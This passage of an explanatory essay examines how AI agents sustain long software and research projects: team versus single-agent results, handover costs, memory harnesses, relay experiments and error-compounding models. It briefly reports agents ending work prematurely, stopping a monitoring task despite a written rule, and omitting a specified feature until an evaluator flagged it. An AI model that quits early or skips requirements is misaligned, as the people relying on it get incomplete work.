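But the port was unusually easy to divide, because the old program already contained the design. Each Zig file specified what the matching Rust file should do, so agents that never saw each other's work could produce parts that fitted together. The agents writing the compiler had to work out more of the design themselves. In both projects, large test suites exposed many of the parts that didn't fit.

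### Comparing teams with single agents

None of the three projects gave a single agent the same job with the same budget, so they can't show how much the extra agents contributed. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post, says single agents had failed at the browser because the task overwhelmed them. But a single agent would have had far fewer tokens to work with than hundreds did.

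Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison on much smaller tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The other three had a coordinator, a discussion among equals, or both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of total reasoning rounds, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team.

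The table gives average success rates on the six benchmarks. The last column gives the range of changes relative to a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
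| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but the results varied very widely. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects one at a time, often thinly.

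The Minecraft tasks required agents to make an object from materials in the right order. A single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team might assign the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was real work. The agents spent their limited budget on messages, and none of them could work ahead because each step depended on the one before it.

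Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark for complexity. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42, yet teams did far better on financial analysis and far worse on Minecraft planning. Whether a team helped therefore probably depended on whether the task had parts that agents could work on separately, rather than on its general difficulty.

Teams also tended to help less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination took just as much effort. That may explain the small losses on software repair, though another likely reason is that these tasks are mostly single bug fixes, which are too short to divide much. The evidence is weakest for the two coding benchmarks, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

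Applying these results directly to month-long projects would be a mistake, because Kim and colleagues used teams of up to four agents, models from 2025, and tasks that are short compared with building a compiler or a browser. The budgets were also not equal in every sense, because teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

The comparison also measured success but not finishing time. A team that succeeds no more often than a single agent can still be worth its extra tokens if it finishes sooner and the company needs the program this week. If the company can wait, one agent may be enough, judging by the gotree run.

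## Passing a project through a series of short runs

Agents can also divide a project by taking turns. At each *handover*, one run ends and another continues the work from the project's files and notes. Taking turns doesn't save calendar time by itself, but each agent only has to stay coherent for its own turn.

Taking turns can also work on projects that a team can't speed up. In the invoicing program's import tool, each repair exposes the next fault, so twenty agents can't work at the same time. They could instead fix one fault each in turn, if each agent learned from the notes what the earlier ones had changed.

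### Why longer projects may be easier to divide

In March 2026, Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Her first example was the one-hour task of finding out why a single test fails. The task would go badly if one programmer added a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the code, because each action depends on the ones before it.

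A simple browser game takes about eight hours to write. The work has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting each other. The rules one programmer is writing depend on how the graphics work, and another programmer handling the player's input ends up changing the main loop. Cotra thinks the fastest way to finish is probably for one person to write the whole game in a day.

Even someone working alone on a month-long project may benefit from writing a design document and dividing the work into a list of tasks. One person can then build an online shop's checkout, for example, while another builds its inventory screen. Teams can nearly always break a project of several person-years into milestones, and Cotra thinks they should.

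She concludes that few tasks intrinsically take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. She suspects most large software projects are collections of pieces that take a few weeks each. Her possible exception is a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture.

Cotra argues that if an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the current goal, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that none would need a lasting overview of the project.

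"Consistently" is a much higher standard than the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon. METR's test included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra guessed that horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. On METR's curve with k = 1, an agent with a 100-hour horizon would still fail at about 44% of 80-hour tasks.

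Cotra doubts that the extreme version is true. Even on projects with careful task lists, people benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole project that the lists don't fully capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this grasp to carry it out might itself take two months.

This is a serious problem for her conditional conclusion. Two months is about 334 working hours, so an agent limited to 80-hour tasks couldn't write the plan in one run. Agents would have to divide the planning too, and planning is probably the part of a project that most needs an overview. Cursor's planners created other planners for particular areas, but the browser they produced is weak evidence that agents can plan well this way.

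Cotra nevertheless thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so it could be practical to have them do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams ever do, although she says it isn't clear how far this will go. But her argument rests on familiar examples in which the people dividing the work usually know the project and can answer each other's questions, which puts them in an easier position than an agent that starts with only a folder of notes.

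A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument with a lower threshold, tentatively guessing that most tasks break down into eight-hour pieces. This is compatible with Cotra's browser game, since a piece that is hard to divide further can still be one of many in a larger project. The reader also asks what a person would even do to help an agent stuck on a week-long problem that nobody could divide.

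In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 Redwood Research post about software engineering (SWE), Ryan Greenblatt suggests where such tangles might occur. He thinks programs whose parts run at the same time, on one or many computers, and programs that depend heavily on algorithms are much harder to build through a series of small improvements. A lot of other software can be built by completing many separate tasks.

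### Measuring a project by the length of each turn

Greenblatt argued in a post that agents could often complete software projects that would take people months or years, if the results were easy to check. A commenter suggested instead measuring such projects by how many hours each person would need to work on them if there were no limit on the number of people. This minimum could be called the project's *relay length*.

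Suppose engineers who each stay for three days could finish the invoicing program, but engineers who each stay for one day could not. Its relay length is then between 8 and 24 working hours, although its solo time is still 167 hours. Its team time is at least 40 hours because of the critical path. Relay length can be much shorter than team time because people can take turns along a critical path but can't work on all of it at once.

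The commenter thought that the projects Greenblatt described probably had relay lengths of a few days or a week, not months or a year. If the job is to rebuild an existing program that comes with tests, a newcomer can make a useful contribution in a few days. They can choose a failing test, see what the original program does, write the missing part and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else has broken. People can split up the search for security flaws in a similar way, by looking in different places and following up the most promising leads.

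The commenter added that a huge team of newcomers would probably make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and would write code that was hard to maintain. Agents' work on rebuilding tasks has roughly the same faults. The commenter therefore attributed much of the agents' success to how easily these projects can be divided, and expected less impressive results on projects that newcomers couldn't take over.

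Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that these projects had relay lengths of a few days. But he had been assuming agents that cost between 1% and 100% of what people would cost for the same task, rather than unlimited budgets, so he proposed a version with a limit on labour. Under this version, an agent has a one-week horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before being replaced, and whose total labour is no more than about 100 times what the task would normally require.

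Some limit is necessary because, with unlimited labour and a perfect test, people could make random changes for ten minutes each until someone happened to produce a working program. The relay length would then be ten minutes for almost any task.

Greenblatt argued that agents with even a one-week relay horizon might speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week time horizon would matter much less. The commenter accepted this but expected such agents to learn less on the job, speed up mainly the work that divides easily, and need people closely involved for longer.

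Greenblatt was also less sure that people working in turns are a good model for agents. He thought that agents might soon be unusually good at leaving notes for each other and resuming work from little context, and that they are already much better than people at taking in the complicated state of a project if it is clearly written down. An agent might then manage with shorter turns than a person on the same project. He suggested that it might be simpler to keep the ordinary time horizon and report it separately for different kinds of task.

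Greenblatt's own harness, which mostly works by dividing tasks among agents, somewhat supports Cotra's doubt. Redwood Research's post reports that his agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who didn't know the project well, for example because they had lost sight of the bigger picture. Greenblatt expected large gains if a person gave them 15 minutes of tips every day or so, although he found that agents weren't very good at using advice. If that is enough, a person could supply the overview the agents lack in about five hours per working month.

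### What handovers cost

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much work handovers add. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a project needs H hours of progress. Each worker stays for T hours and spends the first c of them finding out what the earlier workers did. Each worker then contributes T − c hours of progress, so the project needs H/(T − c) workers, and

total labour = H × T/(T − c)

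For the invoicing program, H is 167. The table shows what happens if each worker needs two hours to pick up the project.

| Length of each turn | Workers, rounded up | Total labour | Extra labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5 | About 176 hours | 5% |
| 8 hours | 28 | About 223 hours | 33% |
| 3 hours | 167 | 501 hours | 200% |
| 2 hours | No number is enough | Never finishes | – |

The total labour rises slowly at first as turns get shorter, and then very steeply. Cutting the turns from 40 hours to 8 adds about 47 hours, but cutting them from 8 to 3 adds another 278. Workers with two-hour turns spend all their time catching up.

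Rewriting the formula as H/(1 − c/T) shows that, for a given H, the extra labour depends only on the ratio of c to T. Two-hour turns with half an hour of catching up take the same total labour as eight-hour turns with two hours of catching up. Halving the catch-up time therefore saves as much labour as doubling the length of each turn. An agent that does everything ten times as fast as a person has the same ratio, so it loses the same share of its time. It loses a smaller share only if its speed advantage over a person is greater for catching up than for the rest of the work, as Greenblatt believes it is.

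Under this model, Greenblatt's limit is generous. Total labour stays within 100 times the normal amount as long as catching up takes no more than 99% of each turn. In a 40-hour week, a worker could spend 39.6 hours reading and only 24 minutes making progress.

A company would never pay people to work that way, but it might use agents that way. If an engineer earns $100 an hour, a 167-hour month costs $16,700. That is about 67 times the $251 that Epoch AI spent on the gotree run, which may have replaced about a month of human work. At that price, agents could spend most of their time on handovers and still cost less than the engineer.

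In practice c may grow, because later workers have more to read. Suppose each worker needs one hour to catch up on every 40 hours of progress already made. With eight-hour turns, the invoicing program takes roughly 235 hours of labour, not much more than before. With four-hour turns, the project passes its halfway point after about 117 hours of labour but never finishes, because catching up takes almost the whole of each turn as progress approaches 160 hours.

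A good design can prevent this. If the tax rules depend on the rest of the program only through the database layout, someone new to them can read that layout and ignore the import tool. The time needed to catch up then depends on the size of the piece rather than the whole project.

The model assumes that c hours of reading give a worker everything useful that the earlier workers knew, so it leaves out knowledge that nobody can write down. An engineer who has spent three weeks with the old records may have a good sense of which ones to distrust without being able to explain it. Her successors couldn't learn this by reading, so they would have to relearn it from the records themselves or make mistakes that she would have avoided.

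It also leaves out the labour of making the plan, which could exceed the labour of handovers. Cotra's six-month project takes about 1,002 hours. With 80-hour turns and two hours of catching up per turn, handovers would add only about 26 hours, while her two months of planning could add as many as 334. The real figure for planning would be somewhat lower, because a person working alone would do some planning too.

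The model also assumes that one person can stop any piece of work and another can resume it. That may be nearly true of writing screens for an invoicing program. But if a proof depends on an idea that comes only after 60 hours of thinking about one problem, a series of mathematicians with 40 hours each might never have it, however many there were.

### Ought's experiments with short turns

Years before agents could write a compiler, researchers were testing how far people could divide up thinking. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this idea *factored cognition*. Its *2018 07 16 progress update* describes the aim as answering difficult questions by breaking the work into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture".

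Ought (2018) presented the project as research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One approach was to train an AI to imitate short pieces of human work and then combine many copies of it. One reader of the experiments commented that it is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than in ten years. The approach would be competitive only if short pieces of work could be combined to do difficult work.

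In theory, a series of short runs can do anything a computer can calculate. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* describes a demonstration by Derek Elkins, one of its engineers, using the lambda calculus, a simple formal language that can express any computation. His system recorded how a person broke two small expressions into steps, and it could then evaluate every other expression without help. But Elkins already knew a complete procedure for the task. Most month-long projects have no such procedure, so somebody has to work out the steps.

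Ought's experiments with people were less encouraging. In its Mosaic software, participants divided a question into smaller questions, and each participant saw only one part of the resulting tree of questions. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each part. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about 12 times as long.

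If catching up were the only reason for the delay, the handover model would imply that participants spent about 82 of their 90 seconds catching up. Some of the time must have gone into dividing the questions, so the true figure is probably lower. Ought also found that the time limit made people frantic, which may have made the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much text people could pass on, for example to 400 characters, instead of how long they could think.

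Ought's Relay experiment was closer to how agents work on software. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. Players shared a code editor and a document for notes, and the website could check the final answer automatically.

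Ought reports that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, working for about 47 hours in total. They solved four. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), give slightly higher totals of 103 people and 48 hours, but the same four solutions. They estimate that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

Most of the problems got very little work, so four out of 40 is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The average problem had seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five turns. If catching up took half of every turn, 70 minutes of labour would yield only 35 minutes of progress, too little for many problems in that range even if the relay worked as well as the model allows.

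The longest chain is stronger evidence of a real difficulty. Forty-one players worked on the problem Pandigital Step Numbers for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line, which affected how the program recorded the first digit of each number, was still there at the end. By then the problem and the code were so complicated that players had trouble finding the mistake in ten minutes. One person with an uninterrupted hour might well have found it.

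Some chains went better. On one problem, three players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer with an absolute error of only about 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure.

Ought had no good comparison with people working alone. Skill varied widely, and some players couldn't have solved the problems even without interruptions. Players needed several attempts to learn that the group did better when each person made a small contribution and prepared the work for the next person than when each tried to get as far as possible. Most players were strangers, so they couldn't be confident that the code they received was correct. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on these problems than people working alone, and think that practice might help.

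The turns were also only ten minutes long, far shorter than anything Cotra has in mind. Spending ten minutes reading the problem and the notes would use up a Relay player's whole turn, but only about 0.2% of an 80-hour turn. Ought's results are a reason to doubt very short runs, but they aren't good evidence against dividing a month of work into pieces of a few days.

Ought later switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of experts' work (Ought, 2019). In one experiment (Ought, 2020), participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They could identify some bad arguments from an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Context seems to matter for judging work as well as for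 producing it.

The Relay players' experience suggests that a handover takes less time when the notes give a clear next step. One player, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans' post, remembers sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but didn't say what to do next. In a few cases, reading it took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when the notes named a specific job. On one problem about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem.

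Another reader suggested telling one player in every few to spend the whole turn organising the notes. Players had already proposed this in at least one of the shared documents. Under the handover model, it could be worth the time. If catching up takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn, four players make eight minutes of progress in total. If one of the four instead spends a turn improving the notes, and the other three then need only five minutes each to catch up, those three make 15 minutes of progress.

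## What must be remembered from one run to the next

An agent starts a new run with the model's training, its instructions and the files it can open. It doesn't know what earlier agents worked out unless they or the harness wrote it down. In a project that spans many runs, files therefore have to hold what an engineer would remember over a month.

A bigger context window doesn't remove the need to save information between runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that the length of a task, the size of a model's context window and the memory of the whole system can vary independently. Even a model with an enormous window remembers nothing from earlier sessions if each one starts blank, while a model with a small window can get through a long project if its harness keeps the right information.

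### One handover, step by step

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a simple method for coding projects. In the first run, an agent called the initializer sets up the files that later agents will need. A conference page from AI Engineer lists them: a list of features, a progress file, a version history of the code, a script that starts the program, and a flag for each feature that shows whether it passes its tests. In every later run, an agent makes some progress on the features and updates the files.

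Suppose this harness is building the invoicing program, and an agent has just added the German tax rules. Before its run ends, it saves the code with a short description of the change and sets the flag for German tax to "passing". It also writes in the progress file that credit notes still use the wrong rate. The next agent reads the progress file and the recent history, starts the program with the script, and either fixes the credit notes or picks a feature that doesn't pass yet. It never sees the hundreds of commands and error messages from the previous run.

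Losing most of those messages does no harm, but some may explain a decision. Perhaps the first agent tried putting the tax rates directly in the code, found that a rate change in July would alter invoices from May, and moved the rates to a dated table in the database. If the first agent recorded only where the rates are now, the agent that adds the French rules may find the table awkward and put the rates back in the code. An engineer who had spent an afternoon on those May invoices would probably remember why the table was there.

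The agent has to choose what to write down before it knows what the next agent will need. Anthropic mentions this difficulty when introducing its memory tools.

### Compaction or a fresh start

Compaction lets the same run continue, but it also requires choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the usual ways of shortening a context make this choice irreversible, which can cause failures because it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents therefore stores a complete log of events outside the context window. An agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular change.

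An agent can use the log to recover what it has forgotten, but only if it notices that something is missing. An agent that doesn't know about the trouble with the May invoices has no reason to search the log for it.

The alternative to compaction is a reset, in which the harness ends the run and starts a new agent with an empty context and a handover file. In a 2026 post on harness design, an engineer at Anthropic explains why resets were once necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because the agent still didn't start with an empty context. Resets did, although they required extra tokens and time and depended on a good handover file.

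This behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The number of handovers a project needs depends partly on the model, and a single new release can change that number.

The engineer also took other parts out of the harness. The harness had a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a builder that worked on one feature at a time, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program to look for faults. The engineer first removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and it wasn't clear which parts mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time.

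With Claude Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed its work split into single features. It worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole job took about four hours and cost $124. The planner was still useful, because without it the builder started with no specification and made a program with fewer features.

Even with a specification, the builder left things out. The specification for the music program required that users be able to drag clips along the timeline, but they couldn't until the evaluator reported the gap. One engineer's judgement of a few programs is not a controlled test, but this fault shows that an agent can have a written requirement and still not act on it.

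### OneDayAgent with its parts switched off

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *OneDayAgent*, using 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a subject on the web and then revising a slide deck. Their harness divides each request into up to six subtasks. After each subtask, the agent submits a short answer and a list of the files it has made. The next subtask starts with that answer, the file list and the original request, but without the full record of earlier actions. If the context reaches 90% of its budget during a subtask, the harness summarises the earlier rounds and keeps the request and the latest actions in full. After the last subtask, it checks the finished product against the original request and tries to repair any defects.

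They switched off the division into subtasks and the final check, separately and together, using the same model (GLM-5.2) each time.

| Parts in use | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Division into subtasks | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

Using both parts raised the score by five points and almost doubled the time. The final check alone produced most of that gain and added about two minutes. The version with neither part still beat the full harness on 12 tasks.

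Zheng and colleagues never switched off the memory because, they report, agents without it ran out of context or lost track of the task and couldn't finish. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the memory's effect, which matters most here. The best indirect evidence is that 35 of the 104 tasks needed at least one round of compression, and the number of rounds had almost no correlation with the score. Compression therefore did no obvious damage, at least on these tasks, which took under an hour on average.

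Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, compared one continuous session with a chain of fresh workers. In the chain, a manager agent keeps a record of the requirements, the files produced and the facts discovered, and writes a brief for one subtask. A worker with an empty context carries out the subtask in at most 30 minutes. Another agent then inspects the result but cannot change it. The harness discards the worker's history, and the record lists as complete only what the inspector has confirmed.

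Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of the 114 tasks in WeaveBench, a computer-use benchmark, in an ordinary Claude Code session. With the manager, workers and inspector, it passed 80.7%. It also used 2.3 times as many tokens, and some of the gain must come from the inspections.

Two attempts at analysing network traffic in Wireshark show what the record itself can add. In the ordinary session, the agent noticed that a dialog box wasn't responding, yet it kept returning to that box for more than 400 steps. In the other attempt, the manager noted the failure and listed the evidence still missing, and later workers went straight to collecting it. This attempt scored 0.92, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary session. The agent with the longer memory did worse because the fact it needed was somewhere in a very long history instead of in a short list.

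### Ten days in 211 ticks

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest documented test of such a system, a September 2026 experiment at Salesforce. An agent reproduced a published result over ten days while a person checked on it once a day.

The result concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Training can go faster if it uses attempts made by a slightly older version of the model. According to the published result, training collapses when these attempts are too old, and a statistical correction prevents the collapse. The agent had to show both effects in models of two sizes, using at most 3,000 GPU-hours.

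A capable model, the *driver*, made the decisions. A timer started it for short sessions, which Nijkamp and colleagues call ticks. At each tick, the driver read the project's state, applied rules it had fixed in advance (such as when to stop a failing experiment), decided what to do, assigned work, recorded the new state and set the time of the next tick. The harness prevented a tick from ending until the driver had updated its main state file, the checkpoint.

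Workers, most of them cheaper models, did the coding and ran the experiments. Each worker got a single-file brief with the task, the goal, the files to read, the constraints and what to report back. The driver was not allowed to read more than 40 lines of any log or source file. If it needed to know more, a worker read the file and summarised it.

The project ran on the timer for eight of its ten days. It took 211 ticks, 438 worker sessions and about 40 experiments, and the driver's context was wiped or compacted 47 times. If the timer ran day and night, a tick came about every 55 minutes, and the driver kept the same context for four or five ticks, or roughly four hours.

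After each reset, the driver read the checkpoint, the person's earlier answers, the plan, the open questions and a card for each active experiment, in that order. Each card listed the hypothesis, the criteria for success and for stopping early, and the limit on computing. A journal that agents could add to but not edit took priority over the checkpoint if it was more recent.

These files were enough for the agent to continue the project through five phases, including a move to different training software. The agent reproduced the result at both model sizes.

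Lessons from early in the project also changed what agents did later, although nobody retrained the models. For example, three workers could not find out why each training step of the larger model took 958 seconds. The driver wrote down six possible causes in order of likelihood, then sent a worker new instructions every half hour as results came in. This cut the time to 180 seconds, and the recipe that worked could go into later briefs.

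Writing a lesson down didn't always work, because an agent could have the instruction and still not follow it, as happened with the music program. In another case, a worker that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job did, which could leave a machine idle until the next tick. The driver added a rule against this to every brief, but it happened again. The problem ended only when the harness started blocking workers from stopping while they had a job running.

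The system forgot a great deal in the ordinary sense, although Nijkamp and colleagues describe it as operating without forgetting. They mean that nothing the agent needed existed only in its context. Each reset removed the driver's recent reasoning, and most of what the workers saw survived only in summaries. The state files had a limited length, and the driver overwrote them as the project changed. Nijkamp and colleagues don't report how often a reset led to repeated work or a lost detail, so the project's success shows only that the losses didn't prevent it.

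The project stayed coherent for ten days, but no single run lasted anything like that long, so it does not count as ten days of agent coherence as defined here. It would count if the agent were taken to include the harness and the files as well as the model. Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal" and the plan, and files could hold such a representation. Even then, the model itself would have had to stay coherent for only a few hours at a time, and claims about month-long coherence are usually about the model.

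The person's contribution is hard to isolate. Agents referred 25 matters to the person, about two and a half a day, and nine were decisions the agents weren't allowed to make. Some answers may have supplied an overview that the files lacked. The agents also had a published result to aim for, which is much more guidance than most research projects have.

The ten days also aren't a time horizon, because nobody timed a person on the same job. The experiments used 2,215 hours of GPU time, so the driver probably spent much of the ten days waiting. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof because they ran it once and didn't compare it with another system.

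### What insiders know

Knowledge that nobody wrote down can't be passed on through notes, and METR has measured how much an insider's knowledge can matter on small jobs. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long its maintainers and outside contractors needed to resolve them. Work scored 1 if the maintainers could accept it as it was, and 0.25 if it needed changes first.

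| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a data pipeline | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Change to a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times, which supports METR's view of task length as the time a newcomer needs. For example, adding the comments was the easiest issue for maintainers, but the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) failed at it in about 30 attempts.

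If the same ratio held for month-long tasks, an insider might need only 9 to 33 hours for a task that METR rates at 167 hours. An agent with a one-month horizon would then replace about a week or less of an experienced employee's work.

The ratio probably doesn't hold at that length, though. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer, which is nearly the same for every issue. They seem to have needed a fixed amount of time to find their way around, equivalent to a catch-up time of a little over an hour in the handover model. On a month-long project, a newcomer would spend that time once and then be almost as fast as an insider, while a series of newcomers would spend it at every handover.

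Four small issues aren't enough to show which reading is right, and a harder project might depend on knowledge that takes weeks to acquire. Also, the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the larger context of the code. Better notes would help more with the models' problem than with the contractors'.

### Context that nobody recorded

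Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* asks why people still write their own emails when models can do software tasks that take an hour. Part of its answer is that real tasks depend on context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the user wants the job. It can't follow up on a conversation it didn't hear, or describe what it is like to work at Epoch AI.

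Some of this is easy to fix, for example by giving the model access to a calendar. Fixing other parts would require recording people's conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. According to the essay, being able to automate every one-second task wouldn't automate the economy, because splitting work into such small pieces makes each piece depend heavily on context.

Never learning a fact is a harder problem than forgetting it. The engineer on the invoicing program might learn over lunch that the accounts department retypes half its invoices by hand, and change the screens to suit. An agent would not have heard that conversation, so even a perfect harness would have no record of it to pass on at each handover.

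The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument about skill in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He accepts that training a model once to use common tools such as browsers makes sense, since every copy then has the skill. But he thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company or situation, and he sees no robust and efficient way for models to learn these. Elsewhere he imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at her first mistake, and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

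The comparison works well for skills that depend on practice, but less well for software. The next saxophone student inherits only written notes, while the next agent also inherits a half-built program and its tests, and this code already contains much of what the earlier agents learned.

People also store new experience differently from AI models. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the brain's hippocampus records new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, so they don't automatically overwrite older ones. AI models store what they learn across the whole network, so training one on a month of a company's work could damage what it learned before. Notes avoid this risk because they don't change the model.

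Greenblatt's point about fast reading and Cotra's about easy documentation partly answer these arguments. A team that used agents heavily might write down the remark about the accounts department because doing so would take almost no effort. Larger context windows would also help. Epoch AI has found that context lengths are growing about 30-fold a year, and it considers very long contexts a possible route to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge over time.

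If a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, 21 working days come to 840,000 tokens, which would already fit in Claude Fable 5.1's one-million-token window. But agents generate far more text than that when doing a month of human work. Having text in context also isn't the same as having learned from it, as the 400 steps in Wireshark show.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that tries to draw lessons from experience instead of just storing it. It reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises the agents' memory. It could find patterns that no single agent noticed, such as a mistake that ten agents each made once. But it only reviews past sessions, so it wouldn't find out about the accounts department either.

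The other evidence from 2026 supports using notes for projects with a clear written goal. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that by March, agents had a 50% time horizon of at least a month on one class of easily checked software tasks. The Bun port had an existing program to copy, and the Salesforce agent had a published result.

Evidence from inside companies is less encouraging. OpenAI's agents did much worse on the company's own research tasks than their benchmark horizons would suggest. Missing context is a plausible reason, though the tasks may also have been harder in other ways. A longer version of METR's comparison would test this more directly. Researchers could give agents all the notes, messages and code a team had produced over several months, then have them work on the team's next issues. If notes can replace a month on the job, the time maintainers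 need for an issue should predict the agents' success better than the time contractors need.

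## How mistakes build up over a long project

An agent that takes over a project inherits the mistakes of earlier runs along with their notes and code. A longer project also gives agents more chances to make mistakes.

Suppose a project has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and nobody repairs anything. If success at one step doesn't affect success at the others, the chance of getting the whole project right is

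p^n

If we treat the invoicing program as 167 one-hour steps, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would finish without a mistake about 19% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts, and at 99.9%, about 85% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps, H, at which success falls to a chosen level s:

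H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A 50% chance of completing the 167 steps of the month-long project requires about 99.6% per step. Hardly anyone would notice a rise from 99% to 99.6% on a test made up of one-hour tasks, but it would raise success on the project from 19% to about 50%. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

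So the calculation doesn't rule out agents completing month-long tasks. Its least realistic assumption is that no mistake is ever fixed, because tests and retries can let an agent correct a step before other work depends on it.

### The half-life model

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

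success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. In this model, nobody has to decide what counts as a step, and an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks that all have to succeed.

A 167-hour task lasts 10.4 half-lives for an agent with a 16-hour half-life. The agent would finish the task in about 0.07% of attempts, or one in 1,400.

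This figure depends heavily on the failure rate staying constant, and it probably doesn't. Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which one can write as

success = 2^(−(t/h)^b)

The failure rate is constant if b is 1 and falls as the task goes on if b is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and Ord accepted the result. The value for people was about 0.4.

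All the curves in the next table have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but they give very different answers for a month-long task.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on a 167-hour task |
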